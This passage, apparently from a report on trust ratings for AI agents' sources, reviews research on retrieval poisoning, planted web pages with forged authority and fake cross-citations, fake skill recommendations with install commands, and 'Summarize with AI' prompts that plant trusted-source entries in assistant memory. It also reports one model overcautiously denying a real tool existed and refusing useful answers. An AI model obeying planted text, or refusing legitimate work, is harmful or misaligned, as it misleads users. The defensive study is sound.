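Another measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions with similar probabilities and compares the average prediction in each group with the share that came true. *The Tag is the Signal* (2026), which scores the credibility of messages on Telegram, uses 15 groups and weights each by its size. If 60 claims rated 0.9 are true 75% of the time, and 40 claims rated 0.6 are true 60% of the time, the error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.09. A rater can have no calibration error and still be useless for choosing between sources. For example, if three quarters of all claims are true, a rater that gives every source 0.75 has an error of zero.

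An agent choosing which of two pages to read needs only their ranking, but an agent combining several sources needs the ratings themselves to be accurate. In the example with four sources, the reliable one outweighed the other three by 2.6 to 1.8. Suppose a generous rater scores the reliable source 0.95 instead of 0.9 and the others 0.7 instead of 0.4. The ranking is the same, but the reliable source now has a weight of 2.8 and the others have 1.8 each, so together they outweigh it by 5.4 to 2.8.

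High correlations can hide this kind of error. Hwang and colleagues resampled the news account's posts to create sources with different shares of true claims, and their estimates of those shares had a correlation of 0.991 with the actual values. But correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise together, so it would be just as high if every estimate were ten points too low.

### Language models as raters

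A developer could avoid most of the work by asking a language model to rate each source. Most research on this tests whether models can rank sources, which they do well when the differences in reliability are large.

*AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026) asked five open models to rank web domains by authority. Qwen3-32B did best, with a rank correlation of 0.75 (1 is a perfect match). When it compared two domains by name alone, it chose the more authoritative one 99% of the time if they were more than five levels apart on a ten-level scale, but only 37% of the time, worse than chance, if they were less than two levels apart. Showing it text from the pages raised the 37% to 73%. When ranking lists of domains, adding page text usually made the results worse.

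The test's standard was PageRank, which measures how many well-linked pages link to a site. The test therefore shows that models can identify prominent sites, but not whether they can identify accurate ones. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that some highly authoritative official sites score poorly because few pages link to them.

Even so, the rankings were useful. The researchers gave each model 120 yes-or-no questions on subjects such as medicine and current affairs, with ten web pages for each question. Qwen3-14B answered 58% correctly when it read all ten pages, 52% when it read only the page most relevant to the question, and 77% when it read only the page whose web address it had rated most authoritative. Choosing by authority improved the accuracy of all five models, by 6 to 18 points. The researchers had mixed prominent and obscure sites and picked subjects prone to misinformation,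 so the gain on ordinary questions would probably be smaller.

Newer models still struggle to pick out every weak source in a set. In *RAGCap-Bench* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), models had to identify the less credible sources among several search results. GPT-5.5 found exactly the right set 35% of the time, and the best model, Qwen3-32B, did so 40% of the time. With partial credit, GPT-5.5 scored 84%. The models often accepted pages that seemed informative even when their origin was doubtful. Judging from the scores, this part of the test appears to have had only about 20 questions. If so, the interval around GPT-5.5's 35% runs from 18% to 57%, which is too wide to rank the leading models.

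For news outlets, researchers usually compare models' ratings with those of professional raters. *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) audited nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta and found that they could rate most of the outlets tested. *Evaluating Credibility and Political Bias in LLMs for News Outlets in Bangladesh* (Prama and Islam) ran a similar audit on Bangladesh's 20 most popular outlets. Larger models often refused to rate an outlet because they had too little information, while smaller ones were more likely to make things up. Refusing lowers a model's coverage, but it is the right response to an unfamiliar site and is much like the Admiralty system's F rating, which means that a source's reliability cannot be judged.

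Agreement with professional raters is weak evidence of calibration. *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) used NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check as benchmarks, but NewsGuard's scores don't measure the share of a source's claims that are true. *Brand-as-Memory*, which compared a model's ranking of eight outlets with Media Bias/Fact Check's, treats a match as agreement with one professional standard, not proof of accuracy. A model could reproduce either rater's scores perfectly and still give an agent the wrong numbers for a weighted vote.

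Agents' confidence in their own answers gives some idea of how inaccurate their probabilities can be. *Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) tested agents on artificial webs with 15,476 articles about invented people and events, spread across 77 sites. Agents could search as much as they liked and had to state their confidence with each answer. Putting one false article at the top of the first search results cut GPT-5's accuracy from 65.1% to 18.2%. Models stayed highly confident when they were wrong. An agent that always stated 90% confidence but was right 18.2% of the time would have a Brier score of 0.66, worse than the 0.25 it would get by always stating 50%. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, and newer ones may do better.

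Artificial webs would also be good for testing trust ratings, because the researchers decide how credible each site is and know which claims are false. An agent could read part of such a web, rate every site, and then be given new claims from the same sites. The researchers could check whether 80% of the new claims from sites rated 0.8 were true.

On the real web, a developer can correct a model's ratings without checking every site. Suppose reviewers draw 220 claims at random from sites that a model rates at about 0.9, and 165 are true. Then about 75% of the claims on sites with that rating are true, give or take six points. Repeating this for other ratings would produce a conversion table. *The Tag is the Signal* uses a smoother version called Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to past scores and results, then tests the corrected probabilities on domains left out of the fitting.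 As long as the curve rises, the sites stay in the same order.

This takes far less work than running 40 checks on each of thousands of sites, but it corrects the model's ratings only on average. If the model gives 0.9 to both Marlow Votes and a careless imitator, both become 0.75, and only checks on the two sites can show which is more reliable. A table based mostly on national news sites might also be wrong for county ones, so the reviewers' sample should include the small local sites that the agent relies on.

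## Do ratings protect against poisoned pages and documents?

RA-RAG worked well against bad sources whose wrong answers were random. But an attacker who controls several sources would have them all give the same wrong answer. Researchers call it retrieval poisoning when an attacker plants false content where an agent will fetch it, so as to change the agent's answer.

### Five planted texts, then one

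Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, picked questions in advance, chose a wrong answer to each (such as "Tim Cook" for the head of OpenAI), and added five false texts per question to collections of up to millions of texts. The systems they tested gave the attacker's answer about 90% of the time. With one collection of 2.7 million texts, they did so 97% of the time, even though the simulated attacker couldn't read the collection or query the model.

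For an attack to succeed, the search step must fetch the planted text, and the model must give the attacker's answer after reading it. To be fetched, the text must resemble the question more closely than nearly all the honest texts do. A large collection offers little protection, because the system passes only a handful of texts to the model and a planted text competes mainly with honest texts on the same subject.

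Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, objected that five planted texts is an unrealistic number. Most of the 50 questions they examined had fewer than three relevant texts among the five that the system fetched, so five planted texts could crowd out the honest ones. Their attack, CorruptRAG, plants one text per question and assumes that the attacker knows the correct answer. Across four OpenAI models and three sets of questions, it succeeded 84% to 98% of the time. The PoisonedRAG method, limited to one text and with no knowledge of the search step, succeeded 52% to 83% of the time. CorruptRAG's single text can outweigh several honest ones because it gives the model a reason to discount them, and models tend to favour information that looks recent.

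Poisoning is hard to stop, and two of the defences that Zhang and colleagues tried worked much less well against CorruptRAG than against other attacks. A language model used as a detector caught 95% of ordinary prompt injections but only 10% of CorruptRAG's texts, and it wrongly flagged a fifth of the clean ones. Giving the answering model additional correct texts cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 69% to 14%, but CorruptRAG's only from 97% to 80%. The models in these tests date from 2024 or earlier, and some newer ones resist planted pages much better.

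Neither team tested source ratings, and how much a rating would help depends on where the attacker puts the text. Zou and colleagues mention edited Wikipedia pages, new malicious websites, and an employee who adds a text to a company's own files. They cite an estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. A false sentence on Wikipedia or in the company's files would carry the source's good rating, at least until somebody noticed. Ratings are more likely to help on the open web, where an attacker will often have to publish on a site with no track record.

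### Planted pages in a web search

In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026), Chen, Ren and colleagues tested agents in that situation with a framework called SearchGEO. GEO stands for generative engine optimisation, the practice of writing pages so that AI systems will use them. They wrote 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, such as which supplements help with type 2 diabetes. For each question, they invented a product or service and planted pages promoting it among ten real search results. The simulated attacker could not use government sites, universities or Wikipedia.

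Each of 13 models was tested on every question seven times, once with clean results and six times with planted pages, for a total of 308 cases per model. The six attacks cover five kinds of manipulation, one of them in two versions. An attack succeeded if the model recommended the invented product, even with a caveat such as "consult your doctor". No model recommended the product when the results were clean.

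| Manipulation | Average of 13 models | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text that gives the agent an order | 0.3% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| Hidden text that poses as evidence | 2.4% | 18.2% | 0.0% |
| A search snippet that doesn't match its page | 1.2% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| One page with forged authority, such as a fake journal | 14.2% | 27.3% | 22.7% |
| Three different pages that seem to agree independently | 24.8% | 72.7% | 34.1% |
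| A fake authority, a review that cites it, and a forum post that cites both | 37.2% | 65.9% | 61.4% |

The overall attack success rate ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash, with GPT-5.4-mini at 0.8%. GPT-5.4-mini also wrote the planted pages and judged the answers, which could have biased its own result in its favor, but spot checks using Claude Opus 4.7 for both tasks gave almost the same results.

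Agents hardly ever followed instructions hidden in a page, but false evidence often misled them. Limiting what outside content can make an agent do would not have prevented the errors caused by false evidence.

Chen and colleagues also varied the number of planted pages for Gemini 3 Flash. The attack succeeded 39% of the time with one source, 55% with two distinct sources that seemed to agree, and 77% with three. Repeating a single authoritative-looking source had almost no effect, although in *Whose Facts Win?* repeated text reversed models' preferences between sources. Moving three planted pages from the top of the results to the middle or bottom also made no clear difference. An attacker therefore gains most by appearing to be several distinct sources, which takes little more than a few extra web pages.

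### A written hierarchy of sources

The planted pages came from sites without a record, so ratings ought to stop this kind of attack. The closest thing to a rating in the experiment was a defence prompt based on guidance from OWASP, a software security non-profit. The prompt gave the model a five-tier hierarchy of evidence, told it to check that domains were authentic, and required two or three independent sources before it accepted a claim. It also warned that any web page might be hostile.

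| Model | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 24.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1% | 12.9% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4% | 6.1% |

The prompt helped all three models, but Gemini's failure rate against the chain of citing pages rose from 65.9% to 68.2%. A hierarchy of source types does little against a fake journal, because the model has to decide which tier the journal belongs to, and the forger designed the page to look like the top tier. The rule about independent sources is similarly weak when the attacker supplies three of them. A rating based on a site's record would be harder to fake, since a journal that appeared last month has no record.

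The surrounding software can matter as much as the prompt. In the default setup of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, fewer attacks succeeded against DeepSeek and MiniMax, but Gemini's failure rate on pages with forged authority rose from 27.3% to 59.1%. The researchers didn't isolate the cause. A developer who tests a ratings file with one model in one setup therefore learns little about how it will work elsewhere.

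Claude Sonnet 4.6, with no ratings or special instructions, did better than any of the three models with the prompt. It often noticed that the planted pages looked coordinated and answered from the remaining ones. This is strong evidence for leaving trust to the model's judgement, at least with that model. GPT-5.4-mini seems to have resisted for a different reason. It searched only 1.4 times per case on average, which suggests that it relied on what it already knew. That would be less useful for anything new.

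Success rates also understate the attackers' influence, because in 15% of the failed attacks that used a chain of citing pages, the answer still moved noticeably towards the invented product. The models also overrated their corrupted answers. On consumer technology questions, they rated the credibility of these answers at 0.61 out of 1 on average, while an outside auditor that didn't know about the attacks gave them 0.30. For answers that had resisted the attack, the models gave 0.80 and the auditor 0.75. An agent that raised a site's rating whenever its own answer seemed sound would therefore raise the ratings of some sites whose pages had misled it.

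### Fake skills and false rejections

Chen and colleagues then tested recommendations that lead directly to an action. A skill is an add-on that lets an agent do a new kind of task, such as handling payroll. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini which OpenClaw skill to install in ten high-stakes situations, first with clean search results and then with three planted pages that all recommended the same nonexistent skill.

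GPT-5.4-mini gave sensible answers to all ten clean questions. Under attack, it recommended the fake skill all ten times and included the command to install it. In a wider test of three families of skills, it accepted 17 of 18 fakes, and the larger GPT-5.5 accepted 16. The model that rarely fell for invented supplements and password managers may have done so much worse here because it knew much less about skills.

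Claude accepted none of the fakes, but it also gave no useful answers to the ten clean questions. In eight, it denied that OpenClaw, or a way of adding skills to it, was genuine. These denials stopped when the researchers changed four tasks so that the agent would only read information, though Claude still usually failed to give a useful answer. Claude also made no such denials in small tests with another agent and with ordinary programming tools. Its caution seems to have depended on both the stakes of the task and the unfamiliar name.

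Claude's attack success rate was zero, a perfect score on the usual measure. *Utility Under Attack* (2026), a paper on poisoned agent memory, points out that this measure can't detect excessive caution, because a system that rejects everything also scores zero. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) therefore measures both how much planted text gets past a defence and how much honest evidence survives it. Tests of trust ratings should measure both too. In the skill test, a maintained record of genuine skills might have helped both models, since GPT-5.4-mini would have found no entry for the fake ones and Claude would have found OpenClaw listed.

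### The largest consistent set

Software can also compare the pages with each other before the model writes its answer. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, combine this with a ranking of the pages by reliability, which can come from a search engine or from explicit scores. With ten pages, their method works as follows:

1. The language model answers the question ten times, using one page each time. The software drops any page that doesn't help with the question.
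2. A smaller model compares every pair of answers. If it puts the probability of a contradiction at 50% or more, the software draws a line between the two pages. The result is a contradiction graph.
3. The software finds the largest set of pages with no lines between them. If there is a tie, it picks the set with the higher-ranked pages.
4. The language model answers again, using only the pages in that set.

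In a hypothetical case, the Marlow County notice and the site Marlow Votes rank first and second and give October 27 as the ballot deadline, while two planted pages give October 31. Each date has two pages behind it, so the agent uses the ranking to break the tie and answers October 27. If the attacker plants a third page, the agent answers October 31, even though the planted pages rank last. This version of the method uses reliability only to break ties, so raising the county's rating would not change the result.

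Shen and colleagues prove that the method works under certain conditions. Let k be the number of pages, m the number of honest ones, ε₁ the chance that the smaller model sees a contradiction between two honest pages, and ε₂ the chance that it misses one between an honest page and a planted page. The attacker may control at most a fifth of the pages, and the error rates must satisfy

ε₁ < μ/m and ε₂ < ((1 − μ)m − 1) / ((1 + δ)em)

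for some μ between 0 and ½ and a small positive δ, where e is about 2.72. If k is large enough, the chance that any planted page ends up in the chosen set then shrinks exponentially as k grows.

To get a feel for these limits, take ten pages, two of them planted, and set μ to ¼. The smaller model may then see false contradictions between honest pages about 3% of the time at most, and may miss about 23% of the real ones. With twenty pages, the first limit falls to about 1.6%. The model that Shen and colleagues used classifies 91% of ordinary sentence pairs correctly and 70% of deliberately difficult ones. Those figures cover every kind of mistake, so they don't settle whether the model meets the limits, but 3% looks demanding. (With a model that never made mistakes, the method would pick out exactly the honest pages as long as they were in the majority.)

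In the proof, "honest" means only that the attacker didn't write the page, so sites that copied each other's errors could still form the largest consistent set. The proof also assumes that honest pages mostly agree, which is reasonable for ballot deadlines but not for recommendations. If seven honest reviews each prefer a different password manager and the software treats those preferences as contradictions, three planted pages for the same invented product will be the largest consistent set. SearchGEO's strongest attacks planted three pages out of ten, which also exceeds the proof's limit of one fifth.

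Shen and colleagues' own tests were easier because the attacker controlled only one page in most of them. The table shows the share of questions about recent news that each of three models answered correctly when one of ten pages contained a prompt injection.

| Model and method | No attack | Top page attacked | Tenth page attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, ordinary RAG | 64% | 49% | 12% |
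| Mistral-7B, ReliabilityRAG | 70% | 68% | 60% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, ordinary RAG | 64% | 48% | 13% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, ReliabilityRAG | 70% | 66% | 68% |
| GPT-4o-mini, ordinary RAG | 77% | 49% | 64% |
| GPT-4o-mini, ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 76% |

The method prevented most of the damage and had almost no downside when there was no attack. Results were similar when the attacks used false statements instead of injected orders.

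Checking every possible set of pages takes too long when there are 50 of them, so a second version randomly draws 20 pairs of pages, favoring pages with higher weights. The model answers from each pair, and the software looks for the largest consistent set among the 20 answers. Ratings have much more influence here because they determine which pages the model reads. In the tests, each page's weight was 10% lower than the one ranked above it, so the fiftieth page had about a 2% chance of being read. As a result, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy stayed at 77% when the attacker controlled the last page, but fell to 69% when the attacker controlled the first. An honest new page ranked fiftieth would have as little influence as the attacker's page did there.

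This protection assumes that attackers can't easily reach the top of the ranking. Shen and colleagues argue that search engines have spent more than twenty years fighting people who try. *Socrates-RAG* (2026), a newer defence against coordinated false evidence, describes the assumption that rank reflects quality as ReliabilityRAG's distinguishing feature. In *Socrates-RAG*, the model cross-examines the evidence to decide what to search for next, so a doubtful claim leads to another search. That search could find a county notice that the first one missed, if such a notice exists.

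Most defences protect only the question being answered. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) classified 56 works mainly about defence and found that just two offered overall protection across unknown future questions. A good file of source ratings could in principle carry over to new questions, since a site that planted a false deadline today would start with a poor record tomorrow. But the file can't help with a site the agent has never seen.

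### What weight should a new site get?

Attackers can always create more sites without a record, so a lot depends on the rating that such sites start with. With four possible answers, RA-RAG gives a site of reliability w a weight of v = 4w − 1, which is 2.6 for a source rated 0.9. If new sites start at 0.5, each has a weight of 1.0, so three of them total 3.0 and outvote the good source. A lower default makes the attack more expensive:

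| Default rating | Weight of each new site | New sites needed to outvote a source rated 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.0 | 3 |
| 0.40 | 0.6 | 5 |
| 0.30 | 0.2 | 14 |
| 0.25 | 0 | No number is enough |

Someone who can set up three websites can probably set up fourteen, so only the last row is really safe. But at 0.25 the agent also ignores honest new sites. If a court extended the ballot deadline and a hundred new local sites reported it before the county updated its page, the agent would still give the old date.

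The real problem is counting one person's three sites as independent sources, not the default of 0.5. Under Bayes' rule, a source that is right half the time multiplies the odds on its answer by 3, and one that is right 90% of the time multiplies them by 27. Three independent new sites would therefore exactly balance the good source (3 × 3 × 3 = 27), and the vote of 3.0 to 2.6 is close to that. But if one person writes all three sites, they should count as a single source and lose by 1.0 to 2.6.

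*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) measured how much accuracy an agent can lose when it gives a channel low trust by default. It describes Nous, a memory system that limits how far information from a low-trust channel can change an agent's beliefs. In one demonstration, an ordinary memory system always accepted a false claim from the web that a project had moved to a different database, while Nous never did. But when the low-trust channel carried true corrections, the same limit cut accuracy from 100% to an average of 54%, and to 21% in the noisiest conditions. These tests were synthetic, so the exact figures matter less than the size of the drop.

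Nous also had a weakness that any source file would share. When a trusted tool repeated the false claim, the claim took on the tool's high rating, and the attack succeeded every time. The success rate fell back to zero once the system tracked where the claim had first come from. *Utility Under Attack* describes a related computer-checked proof that once an attacker can launder a claim through other sources, no defence based on the claim's content or later history is sound, so the system has to fix each item's origin when it first stores it.

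A developer could also leave the default at 0.5 and cap the combined weight of all unrated sites at 2.0. No number of planted sites could then outvote a source rated 0.9, while honest new sites could still outvote one rated 0.6, which has a weight of 1.4. But the new sites could not outvote the county's outdated page, so the agent should treat several new sites that contradict a good source as a reason to look for the court order. When no rated source covers the question, the cap makes no difference because the planted pages have nothing to outvote.

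### The Pravda network

The best-known real case may depend on that situation. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) recounts that VIGINUM, a French government agency, exposed a network of more than 190 pro-Russian websites in February 2024. This network, known as the Pravda network, published about 3.6 million articles that year. It collects material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers and produces nothing original, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Few people read it, so researchers suspect it is really aimed at language models, a tactic they call LLM grooming.

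In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported on a NewsGuard audit in which ten chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. They concluded that the network was deliberately "infecting" AI systems.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, disagreed with NewsGuard and criticised it for not publishing all its prompts, using obscure ones, and including in its count answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. In April 2025, they repeatedly put 13 prompts to four chatbots from Britain and Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported the false claim and 8% cited the Pravda network, usually while casting doubt on the claim. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

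They attribute the citations to data voids, topics that good sources hardly cover. The ten prompts about very specific claims produced all 34 citations of the network, or about one in nine answers, while the three about widely debunked claims produced none. They argue that if the network had broadly corrupted the chatbots, its sites should have turned up across all kinds of prompts.

This is decent evidence against broad corruption, but much weaker evidence about intent. A propagandist who wanted to influence chatbots would have good reason to write about subjects nobody else covers, and Alyukov and colleagues accept that some voids may be artificial. The test was also small, and it ran about seven weeks after NewsGuard's report, so the companies may already have reacted. Lawfare's view is that some falsehoods drift into AI answers and others are planted there on purpose.

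Later evidence makes the intention more plausible, at least for other Russian operations. In June 2026, Bloomberg reported on leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under Western sanctions. According to InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026), the documents describe plans for Wikipedia-like sites and false think tanks meant to influence search engines and chatbots, including about 200,000 pages aimed at Germany. These plans don't show that anyone succeeded, and the hosting company blocked at least three of the sites.

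In July, the think tank Demos tested the effect of another operation. It took 50 claims from ten articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group under EU and US sanctions, Euronews (2026) reports. Of 3,000 answers from five models, about one in six supported the claims, another 31% used them without mentioning their source, and 52% rebutted them, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, a critical blog post, accepts the one-in-six figure but attributes it to leading questions, and rejects the inference that Russia built the sites to deceive AI models.

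For trust ratings, how a Pravda page's content reaches an agent matters more than why it was published. If the agent finds the page through a search, it can use a shared list of the network's domains to drop it, and little is lost because the material is copied. The agent would also have to trace claims found elsewhere to their origin and check that against the list. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found many links to the network on Wikipedia and in X's Community Notes, and an agent that rated only Wikipedia would miss the connection to Pravda.

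Ratings applied at search time can't remove what a model learned in training. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found the network's pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use as training data, and signs that models had trained on some of them. Developers can apply the same list before training, as TildeOpen's developers did when they excluded the network's domains from its training data.

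Even a complete list leaves the data void open for the next unknown site to fill. A developer could require a total weight of more than 2.0 before an agent states a claim as fact. Under the cap on unrated sites, no number of new pages could reach that total by themselves. The agent would have to say that it had found the claim only on sites without a record, and name them. An honest new site with a true story would be treated the same way until a rated source confirmed the story.

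## Can the ratings themselves be manipulated?

An attacker who can't get past an agent's ratings can try to change them. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that ordinary companies were already attempting something similar. Its security researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, that tried to plant a lasting recommendation in an assistant's memory. Most told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted or authoritative source. The companies worked in fields such as finance, health, law and security.

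The prompts were hidden behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opens the reader's own assistant with a prompt already typed in. The prompt contains a request to summarize the page and an instruction to remember the site in future conversations. An assistant with lasting memory may save that instruction as if it were the reader's own preference. Free software lets any website owner add these buttons. Search Engine Land, a trade publication for search marketers, says one use for them is to link a site with a topic in a reader's assistant, but warns that they don't guarantee citations.

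The saved entry is a very poor trust rating. It is explicit, but it includes no evidence or number of checks, and the company it rates wrote it. Limits on outside content might not catch it, because the request to save it arrives as the user's own message, which systems with such limits normally trust.

Microsoft counted attempts but didn't report how many people clicked, how many entries reached an assistant's memory, or whether any later answers changed. It said the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that several behaviours people had reported in its own Copilot no longer occurred.

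Microsoft also warns that trust in a site can spread to its comment section. Many of the sites were real businesses with professional pages, but they also carried unvetted comments and forum posts. If the agent's file has one entry for the whole domain, a stranger's comment gets the publisher's rating. The file should rate comments separately, much as Wikipedia's editors do with parts of Fox News.

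Because the memory was readable, users could follow Microsoft's advice to open their saved memories and delete any they don't recognise. Nobody can do that with a preference for Walmart buried in a model. But the advice works only if the record is complete. In June 2026, OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT's memory that the system writes in the background and users review through a summary. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the summary may omit details, and the sources listed under an answer may not include everything that shaped it. To remove a saved memory fully, a user must also delete the chat it came from, which in this case is one she started by clicking a button weeks ago.

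### Do planted entries change answers?

Later tests suggest that they often do. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik et al., 2026) tested six models on whether an outside document could plant a false memory, and whether the assistant would retrieve it in a later conversation and act on it. When the models managed their own memory, a crude attack, a fake user review added to the document, planted none of the false memories in Claude Sonnet 4.6 but 79% of them in DeepSeek V4-Pro. An automatically refined attack planted 64% in Claude and almost all of them in GPT-5.5.

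Once retrieved, a planted memory affected between 42% and 85% of conversations on a related topic, depending on the model, but at most 6% of conversations on other topics. An entry praising a cryptocurrency site would therefore probably have no effect until the user asked about investing, and an overseer who tested the assistant with unrelated questions would miss it. These planted memories concerned the user's preferences and beliefs, or how the assistant should behave, so the rates for "trusted source" entries could be different.

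Planted entries have less effect in a fuller memory, because they compete with genuine ones. In *MemoryDojo* (2026), adding a long history of harmless conversations weakened the attacks on every memory system tested. But *MemPoison* (2026) reports that with 500 stored records, planted memories still corrupted 39% to 44% of the behaviour tested in its main comparison.

Some memory software also turns weak remarks into strong entries without any attacker. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) found that two memory products rewrote a casual remark that Alice had been promoted as a flat statement that she was an administrator. Agents deciding whom to let into a system then acted on the statement almost regardless of the source attached to it, and a forged "system of record" worked no better than a bare claim. Wording such as "rumor has it" stopped most of the wrong decisions. Similarly, a voter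 who mentions that Marlow Votes seemed useful last time could end up with an entry that lists it as a trusted source, and anyone auditing the file could not tell that the entry began as a passing remark.

### Many names, one owner

An attacker who can't edit the ratings file directly can try to influence whoever does. If the ratings depend on user feedback or on what other sites publish, the attacker can pose as many users or sites, which is called a Sybil attack. Planted pages create a false consensus in search results in the same way.

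Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack*, showed how hard it is to prevent. He considered a network whose members know each other only through messages, and proved four results about it:

1. If members must pass a test that uses up some resource, such as computing power, an attacker with ten times the minimum resources can pass as ten members.
2. If the tests happen at different times, the attacker can reuse the same resources and create as many identities as it likes.
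3. If existing members can vouch for new ones, a large enough group of attackers can vouch for an unlimited number of fakes.
4. If honest members don't coordinate when they accept newcomers, even a weak attacker can show a different identity to each group. With 12 honest members and three vouchers required, it can gain four identities.

The second result is especially bad for source ratings. Suppose a site must publish 40 true claims before it earns a good rating. An attacker can copy 40 ballot deadlines from county websites and publish them on a hundred domains, so the hundredth good record takes hardly more work than the first. Reviewers could counter this by crediting a site only for claims it was among the first to report, but many honest local sites mostly repeat official notices and would earn little credit.

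Douceur concluded that only a central authority that checks identities can reliably stop the attack. Domain registration doesn't provide that check, because it guarantees only that each name is unique, and one person can buy hundreds of names. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* agrees that certified identity is the only complete remedy, but says it normally requires a manual or in-person check, which can be expensive, and a way to revoke stolen identities. For the sample record on Marlow Votes, a reviewer made such a check by confirming who the site's editor was. Doing the same for thousands of sites would be a large part of the cost of keeping ratings.

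### Starting again under a new name

With the estimate used earlier, (k + 1) / (n + 2), a site with two true claims out of ten scores 0.25, while a new domain with no record scores 0.50. The first site's owner can therefore double its rating by moving to a new domain. Any site rated below the starting value can escape its rating this way for the price of a domain.

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) modeled how changing names freely harms everyone else. In their model, members of a large population meet in random pairs. Two players who cooperate get 1 point each, and two who cheat get nothing. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 and the other loses 1. When names are permanent, everyone can cooperate, because the others will punish a cheat next time. If players can change names freely, a cheat can avoid this punishment by returning as a newcomer.

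The remedy in the model is to make newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting bad treatment until they have a record. Friedman and Resnick prove that, when players occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does significantly better. If a share α of the players leaves each round, the highest average payoff is

1 − α / (2 − α)

That is about 0.95 when a tenth of the players leave each round, compared with 1 for permanent names. Honest newcomers bear most of this 5% loss. An accurate site that opens three weeks before an election could still be distrusted as a newcomer when the polls close.

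Friedman and Resnick also consider charging for names. A fee would replace the dues, but one high enough to deter a rich cheat may keep out poor honest players. A state-funded propaganda network could afford any fee that a volunteer editor in Marlow County could. Friedman and Resnick prefer a certificate that each person can get only once per community. The authority that issues it checks who the person is, but cryptography prevents it from learning which name the person then uses. This would suit reporters who can't safely publish their names. The system would still need an authority that can check identities, and people could lend or sell their certificates.

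### Borrowed names

An attacker can imitate a trusted source instead of building a record of its own. Among the prompts Microsoft found, one promoted a domain that was easy to confuse with a well-known website. Imitation can also work well in online shopping. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a test in which the company Podqi asked chatbots about 151 brands. Risky sites, including some that posed as real retailers or revived defunct ones, appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that showed such a site, 57% recommended it and only 9% warned the shopper against it.

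A ratings file that lists exact domains should do well against imitations, because a lookalike address has no entry. It does much worse when the address is genuine but the owner has changed. If the editor of Marlow Votes retires and lets the domain lapse, whoever buys it also gets the site's record of 36 true claims out of 40.

Friedman and Resnick cite work by the economist Steven Tadelis, who found that owners who can sell their name when they leave have a reason to protect its reputation until then. But a buyer who wants to spread one lie may pay more for the name than an honest successor would. The record should name the owner as well as the domain, and a change of owner should return the site to "cannot be judged", with the old record kept for reference. Reviewers would still miss a private sale in which the named editor stays on as a front.

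### False complaints, and true ones

A rival can also lower a site's rating by reporting invented errors. Marlow Votes scores 0.88 on the estimate above, but it would fall to 0.71 if reviewers accepted ten such reports without checking them. People who can change names risk little by making false complaints. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Short and Distort* (2018) describes the same problem in stock markets, where people who spread false information normally lose credibility but can avoid this by using pseudonyms.

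Checking each complaint keeps out made-up errors, but a rival can also lower a site's score unfairly by reporting real ones. Suppose Marlow Votes has published 400 claims, of which 40 are wrong, and a rival reports 20 of the wrong ones. Every complaint is accurate, yet adding them to the file lowers the score to 0.60 for a site that is right 90% of the time. Reviewers should correct the errors but leave them out of the score, and use the complaints only as a reason to draw a new random sample.

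The damage from a manipulated rating depends on how the system treats low-rated sources. *Utility Under Attack* describes a memory system that ranks stored items partly by the trustworthiness of the channel they came through. When the researcher marked the items containing the correct answers as untrusted and gave trust a high weight, accuracy fell from 86% to 4%, because none of those items reached the model. A rival who gets a site marked down in such a system effectively removes it. The paper suggests limiting how much of the model's input can come from untrusted sources, instead of lowering their scores, so that a few of their items still get through, but nobody has yet tested that design.

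### Writing to the criteria

Raters who publish their criteria also tell propagandists what to imitate. A propagandist can easily add an ownership page, named authors and one trivial correction a year. As calculated earlier, a site that fails only NewsGuard's two criteria about false and irresponsible content still gets 60 points. Chua's steps about a site's age would be harder to satisfy, but a propagandist can buy an old domain. A language model can also invent a staff page in seconds.

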